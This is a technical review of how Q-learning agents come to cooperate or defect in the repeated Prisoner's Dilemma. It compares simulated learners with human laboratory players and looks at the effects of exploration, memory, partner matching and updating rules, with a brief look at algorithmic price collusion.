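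Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a range of Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against one another. The learners differed in how many past rounds they could see, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can retain information from much earlier rounds. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulty against another learner. Those that saw more past rounds, used tables and explored longer did best. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, add that these experiments used a learning rate of 0.2 and let exploration approach zero, and that the learners without memory always ended up defecting.

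The advantage of longer exploration fits Barfuss and Meylahn's suspicion that these learners explored too little. A much larger study by Kasberger and colleagues provides a better test. In that study, the effect of more exploration depends on the payoffs.

### Algorithms and people in the same games

Kasberger and colleagues ran twelve treatments, combining three rewards for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors. The other payoffs were always T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. For each treatment they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory and α = 0.15. The exploration rate started at 1 and declined exponentially. In the baseline schedule, a learner should try each entry in its table about 20 times through random moves alone.

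Training ended once neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The cooperation rate covers the 1,000 rounds that followed.

Earlier laboratory experiments had recorded how people play in eight of the twelve treatments. The researchers ran the other four with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam in 2022 and 2023. Participants played up to 15 games, switching to a new partner from their group of ten after each one.

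The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, including those for two variations in which the algorithms explored more. In one, random moves were expected to try each entry about 1,000 times instead of 20. In the other, exploration faded only to 5% and stayed there until a billion rounds had passed.

| R | δ | Algorithms, baseline | Algorithms, 50 times the exploration | Algorithms, at least 5% exploration | People |
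|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 38 | 8 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 39 | 20 | 3 | 80 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 55 | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 31 | 27 | 16 | 68 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 66 | 81 | 84 | 89 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 60 | 91 | 92 | 88 |

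With the baseline schedule, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve treatments. The highest cooperation rate was 89% for people and 66% for the algorithms, although the paper's text gives the algorithms' maximum as 60%. The gap was widest at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated in about 60% of their choices and the algorithms almost never did. People's averages include their first games, when they were inexperienced, whereas the algorithms were measured only after they were fully trained.

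The difference was statistically significant in eight treatments, but not at R = 40 and δ = 0.90, despite a gap of 41 percentage points. That treatment had only six groups of people, and the algorithms' results had a standard deviation of 45 points around an average of 39%. A spread that wide means that many runs ended close to full cooperation or full defection, and few pairs were near the average.

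Kasberger and colleagues attribute people's advantage in the harder games to a lifetime of learning to cooperate and an ability to guess at a partner's intentions after a few moves. A Q-learner starts with arbitrary numbers in a table and needs a very large number of rounds to learn.

### What more exploration does

More exploration raised cooperation only in the three treatments with the best prospects for it: R = 48 with δ at 0.90 or 0.95, and R = 40 with δ = 0.95. With 50 times the exploration, the algorithms came to cooperate more than people, by 2 and 4 percentage points, when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. Outside those three treatments, cooperation stayed at zero or fell. At R = 40 and δ = 0.90 it halved, and the 5% floor almost eliminated it.

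Barfuss and Meylahn's explanation of the 1990s results may therefore be right, but only if the payoffs and discount factor were favourable. In a less favourable game, longer exploration would have produced even less cooperation.

At R = 32 and δ = 0.95, cooperation fell from 38% to 8% and then to 0.4%, which suggests that most of the baseline cooperation there occurred because the learners had not finished learning. The cooperative strategies in those runs were mainly tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and win-stay-lose-shift. None of them is a best reply to itself in that game, so a learner that kept exploring could have found a better reply.

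The learning rate similarly affects how much the learners find out before exploration fades. In the four treatments with R ≥ 40 and δ ≥ 0.90, always-defect made up about 70% of the learned strategies at α = 0.05, but only about 20% at higher learning rates. Under the averaged dynamics, small learning rates had favoured cooperation. The results probably differ because those learners had unlimited time and perfect information, while a slow learner with fading exploration stops exploring before its estimates have moved very far.

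Averaged over every memory-one setting, the game's parameters affected cooperation much more than the algorithm's did. Raising δ by 0.1 added about 9 percentage points of cooperation, and raising R by 8 added about 16, while raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 added only about 2. These averages combine opposite effects from different games, so they are a poor guide to setting up any particular pair of learners.

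### Which strategies each side uses

The table below shows the percentage of learners with each strategy under the baseline schedule, for the four treatments in which people cooperated most.

| Learned strategy | R = 40, δ = 0.90 | R = 40, δ = 0.95 | R = 48, δ = 0.90 | R = 48, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 43 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | 7 | 9 | 56 | 64 |
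| Tit-for-tat | 7 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| Always-cooperate | 6 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Other | 17 | 17 | 7 | 10 |

People have no Q-values to inspect, so the researchers estimated their strategies from their choices. The method assumes that each person follows one strategy from a fixed list, with occasional mistakes, and finds the mix of strategies that makes the observed choices most likely. In these four treatments, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger together accounted for between 83% and 95% of people's strategies. Many were lenient variants, which wait for two or three defections before punishing. The estimates showed no sign of either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift, the two strategies that accounted for most of the algorithms' cooperation at R = 48.

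Grim trigger seems to be missing from the algorithms' strategies partly because of how the researchers classified them. If a pair finished training outside mutual cooperation, the researchers counted a grim-trigger table as always-defect, because the two behave identically from then on. They say such tables were relatively common. The algorithms hardly ever cooperated under grim trigger. The equilibrium calculations would suggest this, since two grim-trigger players rarely recover from an accident.

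People can use a strategy that recovers badly from mistakes without losing much, because their games are short. At δ = 0.90 a game lasts ten rounds on average, and the next one starts afresh. The algorithms played a single game throughout training, so a pair had to recover from every mistake within that game.

The algorithms' cooperation rate fell at R = 48 when δ rose from 0.90 to 0.95 because win-shift, lose-shift became more common, and two players who follow it cooperate only half the time. The strategy's large share also explains how the average cooperation rate could be near 60% when only 3% of the learners always defected.

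### How win-shift, lose-shift survives

Win-shift, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any discount factor. The learners adopt it anyway because one of their estimates is wrong.

At the start of training, both players act almost at random. Against a random opponent at R = 48 and δ = 0.90, defecting is worth 375 and cooperating 367.5. As exploration fades and both players mostly defect, the true value of defecting falls toward 250, and the learner's estimate, Q(DD, D), falls too. Once Q(DD, D) drops below the outdated Q(DD, C), the learner starts cooperating after mutual defection. If its partner does so at about the same time, both earn 48, which reinforces cooperation.

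This is the first step of the path that Bertrand and colleagues proved for a shared table. Their proof needed optimistic initial values, which the early random play can supply here. That may explain why the researchers found much the same strategies from very different starting tables. At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, for example, raising the initial values to those of random play increased cooperation from 55% to 66% without changing the mix of strategies much.

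In Bertrand and colleagues' proof the learners then move on to win-stay, lose-shift. Under fading exploration they can get stuck halfway. Kasberger and colleagues point out that after mutual defection, the estimate for cooperating moves toward R + δQ(CC, D) and the estimate for defecting moves toward 50 + δQ(DC, D). Cooperation therefore stays ahead only if

Q(CC, D) − Q(DC, D) > (50 − R)/δ.

The true difference is zero, because a win-shift, lose-shift partner defects after both CC and DC. But a pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection visits CC every second round and reaches DC only by accident, so Q(CC, D) rises to reflect the alternation while Q(DC, D) may still reflect the earlier period of mutual defection.

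How large the error must be depends strongly on R. The table shows how many visits to DC would shrink the error below the required size, assuming δ = 0.90, a Q(DC, D) that starts at 250, and visits that each close 15% of the gap.

| R | Correct Q(DC, D) | Error needed to keep cooperating after DD | Visits to DC that remove it | Share of learners using win-shift, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
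| 32 | 283 | 20 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 40 | 321 | 11.1 | 12 | 7% |
| 48 | 359 | 2.2 | 24 | 56% |

At R = 48, an error of less than 1% is enough to sustain the strategy, and correcting that error takes many accidents. At R = 32, a few accidents are enough to correct it. The two variations with more exploration support this account. The share of win-shift, lose-shift fell when the exploration rate never dropped below 5%. It also fell under the longest exploration schedules, where win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy.

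A learner that also updated the entry for the action it did not take would not have such outdated estimates. Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson compared the two kinds of updating in a 2024 working paper, *Lab to algorithms*, using Q-learners with two internal states. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the learners cooperated more when they updated only the entry for the action they took.

### Two or three rounds of memory

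Sandholm and Crites found that longer histories helped, but in the newer simulations the benefit depends on how much the learners explore. The researchers slowed the decline of exploration for the larger tables, so that random moves would still try each entry equally often.

| R | δ | Exploration | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | Baseline | 60% | 49% | 46% |
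| 48 | 0.95 | 50 times | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 50 times | 85% | 97% | 91% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 50 times | 27% | 3% | 0% |

The decline in the first row comes largely from longer versions of win-shift, lose-shift. The two-round version cooperates only if both players defected in each of the last two rounds, so a pair that follows it cooperates in one round out of three. A pair that follows the three-round version cooperates in one out of four. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, this family made up 64% of the total with one round of memory and about 70% with three, so cooperation fell even though always-defect remained rare.

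With much more exploration, extra memory made results more extreme. Pairs with two rounds of memory nearly always cooperated in the two most favourable games, well above the human rate of 88% at R = 48 and δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.75 their cooperation almost disappeared.

### New partners

Unlike the people in the laboratory, the algorithms did not change partners. To test whether this explains the difference, Kasberger and colleagues tried two other ways of matching the algorithms.

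In partner rematching, the same two learners play one game after another. Each game ends with probability 1 − δ after each round, and the learners have a separate state for the first round. Cooperation rates were close to those in the main simulations, and the strategies win-shift lose-shift and win-stay lose-shift were still the main sources of cooperation. Restarting the game every few rounds is therefore not enough to make the algorithms play like people.

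In stranger rematching, each learner in a group of ten plays each new game with another random member of the group, as people do in the laboratory. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

A plausible reason is that the route to win-shift, lose-shift requires two learners to begin cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time. Two permanent partners share a history, which helps their estimates fall together. A learner with nine possible partners is much less likely to meet one that is ready to switch when it is. Training also took longer with ten learners, because all ten had to settle, and the researchers caution that they did not separate this effect from the effect of changing partners.

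The gap between algorithms and people was thus wider in the simulation that most closely imitated the laboratory. Which version is relevant depends on the application. Two sellers that face each other every day resemble permanent partners, while traders in a large market are more like the strangers.

### How well the theory predicts these results

Kasberger and colleagues report that 92% of their high-exploration learners always defected at R = 32 and δ = 0.95. This is unsurprising because the equilibrium calculations rule out win-stay, lose-shift at R = 32, where a player gains more by defecting than it loses in one round of punishment. Kasberger and colleagues, however, describe the strategy as subgame perfect at these values.

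Three rounds of punishment would be just enough to deter defection in that game, because a defector would gain 18 but lose 7 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86), or about 19. A learner needs three rounds of memory to punish for that long. With 50 times the exploration, the cooperation rate at R = 32 and δ = 0.95 was 8% with one or two rounds of memory and 19% with three. The longer punishment may be the reason, but the cooperation rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

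Meylahn and Schäfer's stability boundary, which compares the smallest value gaps of the two equilibria, predicts the results less well. Without exploration, it requires δ above 4.43, 1.53 and 0.65 for the three values of R, so it implies defection should dominate at R = 40 however patient the learners are. But cooperation at R = 40 reached 55% in the baseline and 85% with more exploration. Meylahn and Schäfer derived the boundary for constant exploration, and it does not carry over to fading exploration.

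But fading exploration cannot be the whole explanation. With exploration held at 5%, the boundary for R = 40 rises to 1.77, yet the learners still cooperated 74% of the time at δ = 0.95. The boundary does not account for fluctuations in Q-values, which grow with δ, so it is likely to become inaccurate first at discount factors above 0.85, the highest value in Meylahn and Schäfer's main tests.

### Risk dominance and the basin of always-defect

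Economists who study human players have a different way to judge whether cooperation will emerge. Suppose a player must choose at the start between grim trigger and always-defect, and believes that the other player will use grim trigger with probability p. If p is high, grim trigger has the higher expected payoff, because the two players will probably cooperate for the whole game. If p is low, always-defect is better, because a player using grim trigger will probably get S in the first round and no cooperation afterwards.

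The value of p at which the two choices pay the same is the size of the basin of attraction of always-defect. This basin is a range of beliefs, whereas the basins in the earlier calculations were sets of starting strategies or tables. With payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, its size is

p* = −(1 − δ)S / [ 1 − (1 − δ)(T + S) ].

In the running example at δ = 0.9, p* is 0.02/0.87, or about 0.023, so a player who thinks there is a 3% chance of meeting grim trigger should try to cooperate. Cooperation is risk dominant if p* is at most one half, so that grim trigger is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy. This requires δ ≥ (T − 1 − S)/(T − S), which is 0.41 in the running example, while grim trigger is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.33.

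Unlike the condition for grim trigger to be an equilibrium, the measure depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. It therefore accounts for the risk of being the only one to cooperate.

In the baseline simulations, the algorithms generally cooperated less in treatments with larger basins. Cooperation was below 3% in every treatment with a basin larger than 0.25, and at least 31% in every treatment with a basin smaller than 0.17. In the one treatment between them, with a basin of 0.22, it was 9%. People cooperated under much riskier conditions, reaching 45% with a basin of 0.38 and 60% with a basin of 0.27.

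Across their baseline treatments and all three memory lengths, Kasberger and colleagues estimate that cooperation was 10 percentage points higher where grim trigger was an equilibrium, and another 21 points higher where it was also risk dominant. They report that Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson also found less cooperation among Q-learners when the basin of attraction of always-defect was larger.

### The energy ratio

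Maximilian Schaefer's *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* develops this idea further, with learners that explore at a constant rate. Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates (α) and exploration rates (ε), with 100 pairs of learners for each combination and a million rounds per pair. Both α and ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.1.

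The method applies the same choice between grim trigger and always-defect to a large population in which the more successful strategy spreads. The share of grim-trigger players grows if it starts above p* and shrinks if it starts below. The share behaves like a ball on a hill whose peak is at p*, with full defection at the bottom of one side and full cooperation at the bottom of the other. The basin measures only how far the peak is from full defection. Schaefer also measures the height of the drop on each side, by analogy with the energy a ball gains as it rolls down.

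With R = 1 and P = 0, let a = 1 − (1 − δ)T and b = −(1 − δ)S. The two drops are then

drop toward defection = b p*²(2 − p*)/12

drop toward cooperation = b p*²(2 − p*)/12 + (a − b)/12.

The energy ratio is the second divided by the first. Schaefer found that cooperative strategies start to appear when this ratio reaches

K(α) ε δ/(1 − δ),

where K(α) is a factor fitted to the simulations, which rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,430 at α = 0.1. More exploration and faster learning both raise the ratio that cooperation requires. Schaefer presents the rule as an empirical regularity and does not derive it from the learning process.

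Kasberger and colleagues' simulations with 5% exploration provide an independent test. Their learning rate was 0.15, but the table uses K(0.1), the largest value Schaefer fitted.

| R | δ | Energy ratio | Ratio required | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.95 | 402 | 1,357 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 510 | 643 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 5,060 | 1,357 | 74% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 87 | 214 | 16% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 2,140 | 643 | 84% |
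| 48 | 0.95 | 19,600 | 1,357 | 92% |

In the other six treatments, the ratio is below 30 or grim trigger is not an equilibrium, and cooperation was 0.1% or less. The rule therefore classifies all twelve treatments correctly. The stability boundary misclassifies two of them, R = 40 with δ = 0.95 and R = 48 with δ = 0.75, where it narrowly favours cooperation.

Twelve games is a small sample, and the two rules disagree elsewhere. In the running example with δ = 0.85 and α = ε = 0.1, the energy ratio is about 11 times what Schaefer's rule requires, while the stability boundary implies that defection dominates. Part of the disagreement may come from the simulations behind the two rules. Schaefer's learners started with optimistic values and played for a million rounds, while Meylahn and Schäfer's played for 200 million from various starting points. Schaefer's rule also marks the point at which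 cooperative strategies begin to appear, which may come well before they dominate.

### Why a high correlation is compatible with such different behaviour

Schaefer compared the Q-learners with people in 24 laboratory treatments and found correlations consistently above 0.8. The main measure for people was the share who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. For the algorithms, it was the share of learned strategy pairs that restore cooperation after mutual defection without repeatedly exploiting one player. This share excludes grim trigger but includes pairs that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as two win-shift, lose-shift players do.

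Across the twelve treatments, cooperation rates in Kasberger and colleagues' baseline simulations have a correlation of 0.87 with people's, although people cooperated more in every treatment, by 29 percentage points on average. Higher rewards and higher discount factors encourage both algorithms and people to cooperate, but people respond to weaker incentives.

Schaefer's correlation is also limited because the algorithms did not play exactly the same games as the people. For each laboratory treatment, Schaefer averaged the 100 simulated settings that were closest in energy ratio, adjusted for exploration and learning rate, and in how comfortably grim trigger qualified as an equilibrium. The result is good evidence that these two quantities predict human cooperation. In one treatment where risk dominance favoured cooperation and the energy ratio did not, fewer than half of the participants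 cooperated. The correlation is weaker evidence that a Q-learner and a person would do the same thing in the same game.

The comparison also could not have revealed a difference in strategies. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ in how they respond to defection, but all three begin by cooperating, so a person's first move doesn't show which one they are using.

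## Learners without memory: cooperation without any means of retaliation

When two learners with memory cooperate, their cooperation may depend on the threat of retaliation or on errors in their estimates, as with win-shift, lose-shift. A stateless learner has no memory, so it cannot retaliate. It has only two Q-values, Q(C) and Q(D), and the term for the future in its update, δ max Q(a′), is the same whether it has just cooperated or defected. Against a partner whose behaviour doesn't change, the correct value of defecting is therefore higher than that of cooperating by exactly the gain from defecting in one round. In the running example, this difference is between 0.2 and 0.5 at every discount factor. A stateless learner can prefer to cooperate only if at least one of its estimates is wrong for its partner's current behaviour.

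The memoryless learners in Sandholm and Crites's 1996 experiments always ended up defecting. Later studies found payoffs and settings under which such learners cooperate much of the time, so the learning process must be able to keep producing errors that favour cooperation.

### How the estimates become coupled

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies a game in which two players each have two dollars. Each either keeps the money or puts it in a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. This gives T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. A player gains 2 − g by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so the temptation to keep it weakens as g rises.

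They simulated pairs of stateless Q-learners for 100,000 rounds with α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, starting from optimistic values. They counted a run as defecting if both players defected in more than half of the rounds. Most runs were defecting only at low values of g. At high values, the players cooperated most of the time, with short spells of mutual defection at irregular intervals.

The running example with δ = 0 and α = 0.1 shows how such a spell can begin and end. Suppose both players have been cooperating, so Q(C) is 1 for each. Occasional accidental defections have each earned 1.5 and raised Q(D) to 1.02 for player 1 and 0.97 for player 2.

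| What happens | Player 1: Q(C) | Player 1: Q(D) | Player 2: Q(C) | Player 2: Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Both defect | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Both cooperate | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Player 1 defects because its Q(D) now exceeds its Q(C). Player 2 receives −0.2 for cooperating, which lowers its Q(C) enough for it to defect in the next round. Mutual defection gives each player 0 and lowers both values of Q(D). Neither player cooperated in that round, so their Q(C) values are unchanged and now exceed their Q(D) values. Both players then cooperate in the next round, and each again receives 1.

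Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but each one's payoff depends on both actions, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. The coupling can survive a mistimed switch. If player 2's Q(D) had started at 0.99, player 2 would have defected once more while player 1 cooperated. After that loss, player 1 would have gone back to defecting, and after one more mutual defection both would have resumed cooperating together.

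### A resting point on the line between two actions

To analyse these cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza made each update smaller and the rounds more frequent in proportion, until chance averaged out and each Q-value moved smoothly at its average rate. That rate is proportional to how often the learner takes the corresponding action, whereas Barfuss and Meylahn's averaged dynamics move every Q-value by the same fraction of the gap to its target. At ε = 0.1, a learner updates the Q-value of its preferred action in 95% of rounds and that of the other action in 5%.

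Let c and d be the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting against the partner's current behaviour. While both players prefer to cooperate,

dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) [ c − (1 − δ)Q(C) ]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) [ d + δQ(C) − Q(D) ].

In the running example at ε = 0.1, c is 0.94 and d is 1.425. With δ = 0.9, Q(C) moves toward 9.4. If Q(C) reached 9.4, Q(D) would move toward 1.425 + 0.9 × 9.4 = 9.885 and overtake it. The same happens in any Prisoner's Dilemma because d is always larger than c, so the players can never settle while they both strictly prefer cooperation. They can settle on mutual defection, with Q(D) at 0.75 and Q(C) at 0.535.

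The system can still come to rest where the two Q-values are equal, at about 9.38 in the running example. The table gives the average change per round at that point, divided by α.

| Both players prefer to | Change in Q(C) | Change in Q(D) | Change in cooperation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.002 | +0.024 | −0.023 |
| Defect | −0.054 | −0.820 | +0.766 |

When both players cooperate, Q(C)'s lead over Q(D) shrinks slowly, because accidental defections earn high payoffs but are rare. When both defect, the lead recovers quickly, because the players update Q(D) in almost every round and it is far too high. One round of mutual defection offsets about 34 rounds of mutual cooperation. If the players cooperate 97% of the time, the changes cancel and both values stay at 9.38. Banchio and Mantegazza call this a pseudo-steady state and interpret it as the limit of the simulated cycles as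 the steps become infinitely small.

In their game, the pseudo-steady state exists if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

More exploration removes it because the players then try cooperating against a defector often enough to learn how badly it pays. The discount factor does not appear in the condition, and it cancels out of their formula for the share of time that the players spend cooperating:

| g | T and S, rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0 | Pseudo-steady state needs ε below | Time cooperating at ε = 0.1 |
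|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 and −2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 1.125 and −0.125 | 0.67 | 99% |

Even where the pseudo-steady state exists, some starting values lead to permanent mutual defection.

The analysis also assumes that both players start with identical Q-values. The values then stay identical, so neither player ever switches first and takes a loss like the one that cut player 2's Q(C) from 1 to 0.88. Without this assumption, the four Q-values can move chaotically, but Banchio and Mantegazza found that they still hover near the line where Q(C) and Q(D) are equal, with similar averages over time.

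*Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) had already described this chaotic motion, using payoffs equivalent to g = 1.5. In the paper's account, mutual cooperation lasts until one player begins to gain from defecting. The two then fight, one dominates for a while, and the other rebels. After that they either return to cooperation or fall into permanent mutual defection. At δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the two players averaged about 0.88 and 0.73 on the scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0.

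Wunder and colleagues also argued that some starting values guarantee mutual defection, while with others the players never settle and both earn more than they would from mutual defection. *Learned Collusion* (2023), however, reports that stateless learners can be trapped in defection for long periods, although certain biases in how they choose make this less common.

### One lucky round

The players so far have started with high value estimates, and cooperation already looked attractive to them. Learners that have defected for a long time have accurate estimates of the low payoff from cooperating with a defector, so they need another way to reach cooperation. In *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014) worked out when a single accidental round of mutual cooperation is enough to lead such learners to cooperate.

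After long mutual defection, Q(D) is P/(1 − δ) and Q(C) is lower by P − S. If both players then cooperate by accident, each moves its Q(C) a fraction α of the way toward a target that is higher by R − S. Cooperation becomes the preferred action if

α ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

In the running example, this threshold is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. At α = 0.25, one lucky round raises Q(C) from −0.2 to 0.1, above Q(D) = 0, and the players go on cooperating. At α = 0.1, it raises Q(C) only to −0.08, and they go back to defecting. Fast learning therefore helps stateless learners escape defection because it gives a single lucky round more weight.

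The condition becomes stricter if the learner has recently exploited its partner, since that raises Q(D). If l rounds of mutual defection have followed the exploitation, the condition is

αR ≥ P − (1 − α)S + α(1 − αδ)(1 − α + αδ)ˡ(T − P).

In the running example with α = 0.25, the players need at least 5 rounds of mutual defection before the lucky round if δ = 0, and at least 43 if δ = 0.9, because each mutual defection lowers a learner's Q(D) by 25% when δ = 0 but by only 2.5% when δ = 0.9.

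Moriyama and colleagues tested the effect of the payoffs by varying R while holding T = 100, P = 1 and S = 0, with α = 0.25, δ = 0 and ε = 0.1. They ran 1,000 pairs for 1,000 rounds each and discarded the first 100 rounds. The last two columns follow from the update rule, assuming the learner's estimates were accurate before the first exploitation or accidental defection.

| R | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Mutual defections needed after an exploitation | Accidental defections that end cooperation |
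|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 11% | 3 | 3 |
| 90 | 68% | 1 | 8 |
| 99 | 73% | 1 | 16 |

All four games meet the basic condition, which here requires R ≥ 4. Cooperation is rare at R = 10 because it ends easily. One accidental defection raises Q(D) from 1 to about 26, far above the reward of 10 for mutual cooperation.

The last column considers only a player's own defections. *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game* (Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, 2017) also considers the partner's. With T = 5, R = 4.1, P = 1 and S = 0, a player should stop preferring cooperation after six accidental defections of its own. After only three, however, Q(D) is high enough that a single defection by the partner ends the cooperation. Most spells of cooperation ended with a defection by the partner, and the average spell lasted 73 rounds. Mutual cooperation took up 11% of all rounds, compared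 with the 0.25% expected if both players always preferred to defect and cooperated only by accident.

### Does the cooperation last?

Economists use stochastic stability to find which outcomes persist when accidents are rare. They first identify the outcomes that would last forever without accidents, then count how many simultaneous accidents it takes to leave each one. As accidents become rarer, the players spend almost all their time in the outcomes that are hardest to leave.

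In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) applied this method to a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stateless learners that don't explore can stay forever in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but with ε-greedy exploration, mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome, whatever the learning rate and discount factor.

The difference arises because lone accidents can end mutual cooperation but not mutual defection. Suppose both players defect and have accurate estimates, which in the running example are Q(D) = 0 and Q(C) = −0.2 at any discount factor. A player that cooperates alone receives −0.2, which matches its estimate, so Q(C) does not change. Only simultaneous cooperation can raise Q(C). When both players cooperate, a series of lone defections, possibly far apart, is enough to end the cooperation. A round with one accident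 is 38 times as likely as a round with two at ε = 0.1, and about 4,000 times as likely at ε = 0.001.

How the learners explore can overturn this result. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derived a relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether stateless learners end up cooperating or defecting as their exploration falls to zero. Xu and Zhao point out that Dolgopolov finds stable cooperation under Boltzmann exploration, in which a learner tries an action less often the lower the action's Q-value is. If the learner's Q-value for defecting is low, defections that might end cooperation can be much rarer than under the ε-greedy rule.

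Wunder and colleagues concluded that cooperation becomes more prevalent as exploration approaches zero, while Xu and Zhao proved that it disappears. These results appear to conflict because the two analyses take different limits. Wunder and colleagues' smooth dynamics take the learning rate to zero at a fixed exploration rate, while Xu and Zhao's stochastic stability analysis takes the exploration rate to zero at a fixed learning rate.

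Real software has neither rate at zero, so Xu and Zhao compared the predictions of Banchio and Mantegazza with simulations in the same family of games. Their August 2026 version reports these mismatches:

| Change in the settings | Prediction of the smooth dynamics | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation, over a wider range of g | Less cooperation when g is 1.6 or below |
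| δ from 0.99 to 0.01 | No effect | Much less cooperation when g is 1.6 or below |
| α from 0.05 to 0.005, with ε = 0.00001 | A closer match between theory and simulation | Cooperation only when g is about 1.8 or above |

They attribute the mismatches to the assumption that the players' values stay equal. In a real run the values drift apart, and mutual defection is hard to escape once the players reach it.

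The learners can take an extremely long time to settle on defection, though. With α = 0.005 and ε = 0.00001, they eventually defected even at g = 1.87, where defecting against a cooperator yields only about 7% more than cooperating. The time required grows steeply with g because each accidental defection gains less. A higher discount factor also increases it. At g = 1.6, this effect was modest with α = 0.05 and large with α = 0.15.

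The theorem also does not determine how often learners cooperate when they keep exploring at an ordinary rate such as 0.1. At that rate, both players cooperate by accident about once in 400 rounds of mutual defection, so they have many chances to start cooperating again. The cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza observed at ε = 0.1 are therefore consistent with the theorem.

### Updating the action not taken

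All the learners above use asynchronous updating, which changes only the estimate for the action just taken. With synchronous updating, the learner also calculates the reward the other action would have brought against its partner's actual move, and updates both estimates.

This removes the source of the error. Both targets contain the same δ max Q(a′), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Defection's lead then moves toward T − R after a round in which the partner cooperated, and toward P − S after a round in which the partner defected. Both differences are positive, so once defection takes the lead, no later round can reverse it. In the running example with α = 0.1, if both players cooperate and cooperation leads by 1, defection takes the lead after 11 rounds.

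Banchio and Mantegazza prove that their learners end up playing the dominant action if they update all their estimates at the same speed. Xu and Zhao show that mutual defection is then the only lasting outcome from any starting point, even without exploration.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates price competition between two stateless sellers of identical goods who put no weight on future profit. Each has a unit cost of 2, and a monopolist would charge 10. Synchronous learners quickly reach the competitive price, just above 2, while asynchronous learners settle well above it.

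Random experiments only partly corrected the asynchronous learners' prices, even when the experiments ran for twice as long as the learners had originally taken to settle. Asker and colleagues had more success when they gave the learners the information that demand falls as price rises, which ruled out some estimates for untried prices. Synchronous updating needs more information than ordinary Q-learning, but Asker and colleagues argue that even a simple shopkeeper reasons this way about demand, and that real pricing software probably lies between the two.

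### How a forced deviation separates the two kinds of cooperation

With memory, cooperation and defection can lead to states with different values, so a learner can prefer cooperation without error. More accurate estimates protect cooperation under win-stay, lose-shift, but destroy it between stateless learners. Meylahn and Schäfer note that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, economists who study pricing algorithms, argued that apparent schemes of reward and punishment may be artefacts of the learning process.

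A record of play may not show whether cooperation depends on retaliation. In the first table above, player 2 defected immediately after player 1 did, and both then resumed cooperating, which looks much like retaliation and forgiveness. Banchio and Mantegazza even say that the outcomes of coupling are indistinguishable from those of a market in which sellers collude but monitor each other imperfectly.

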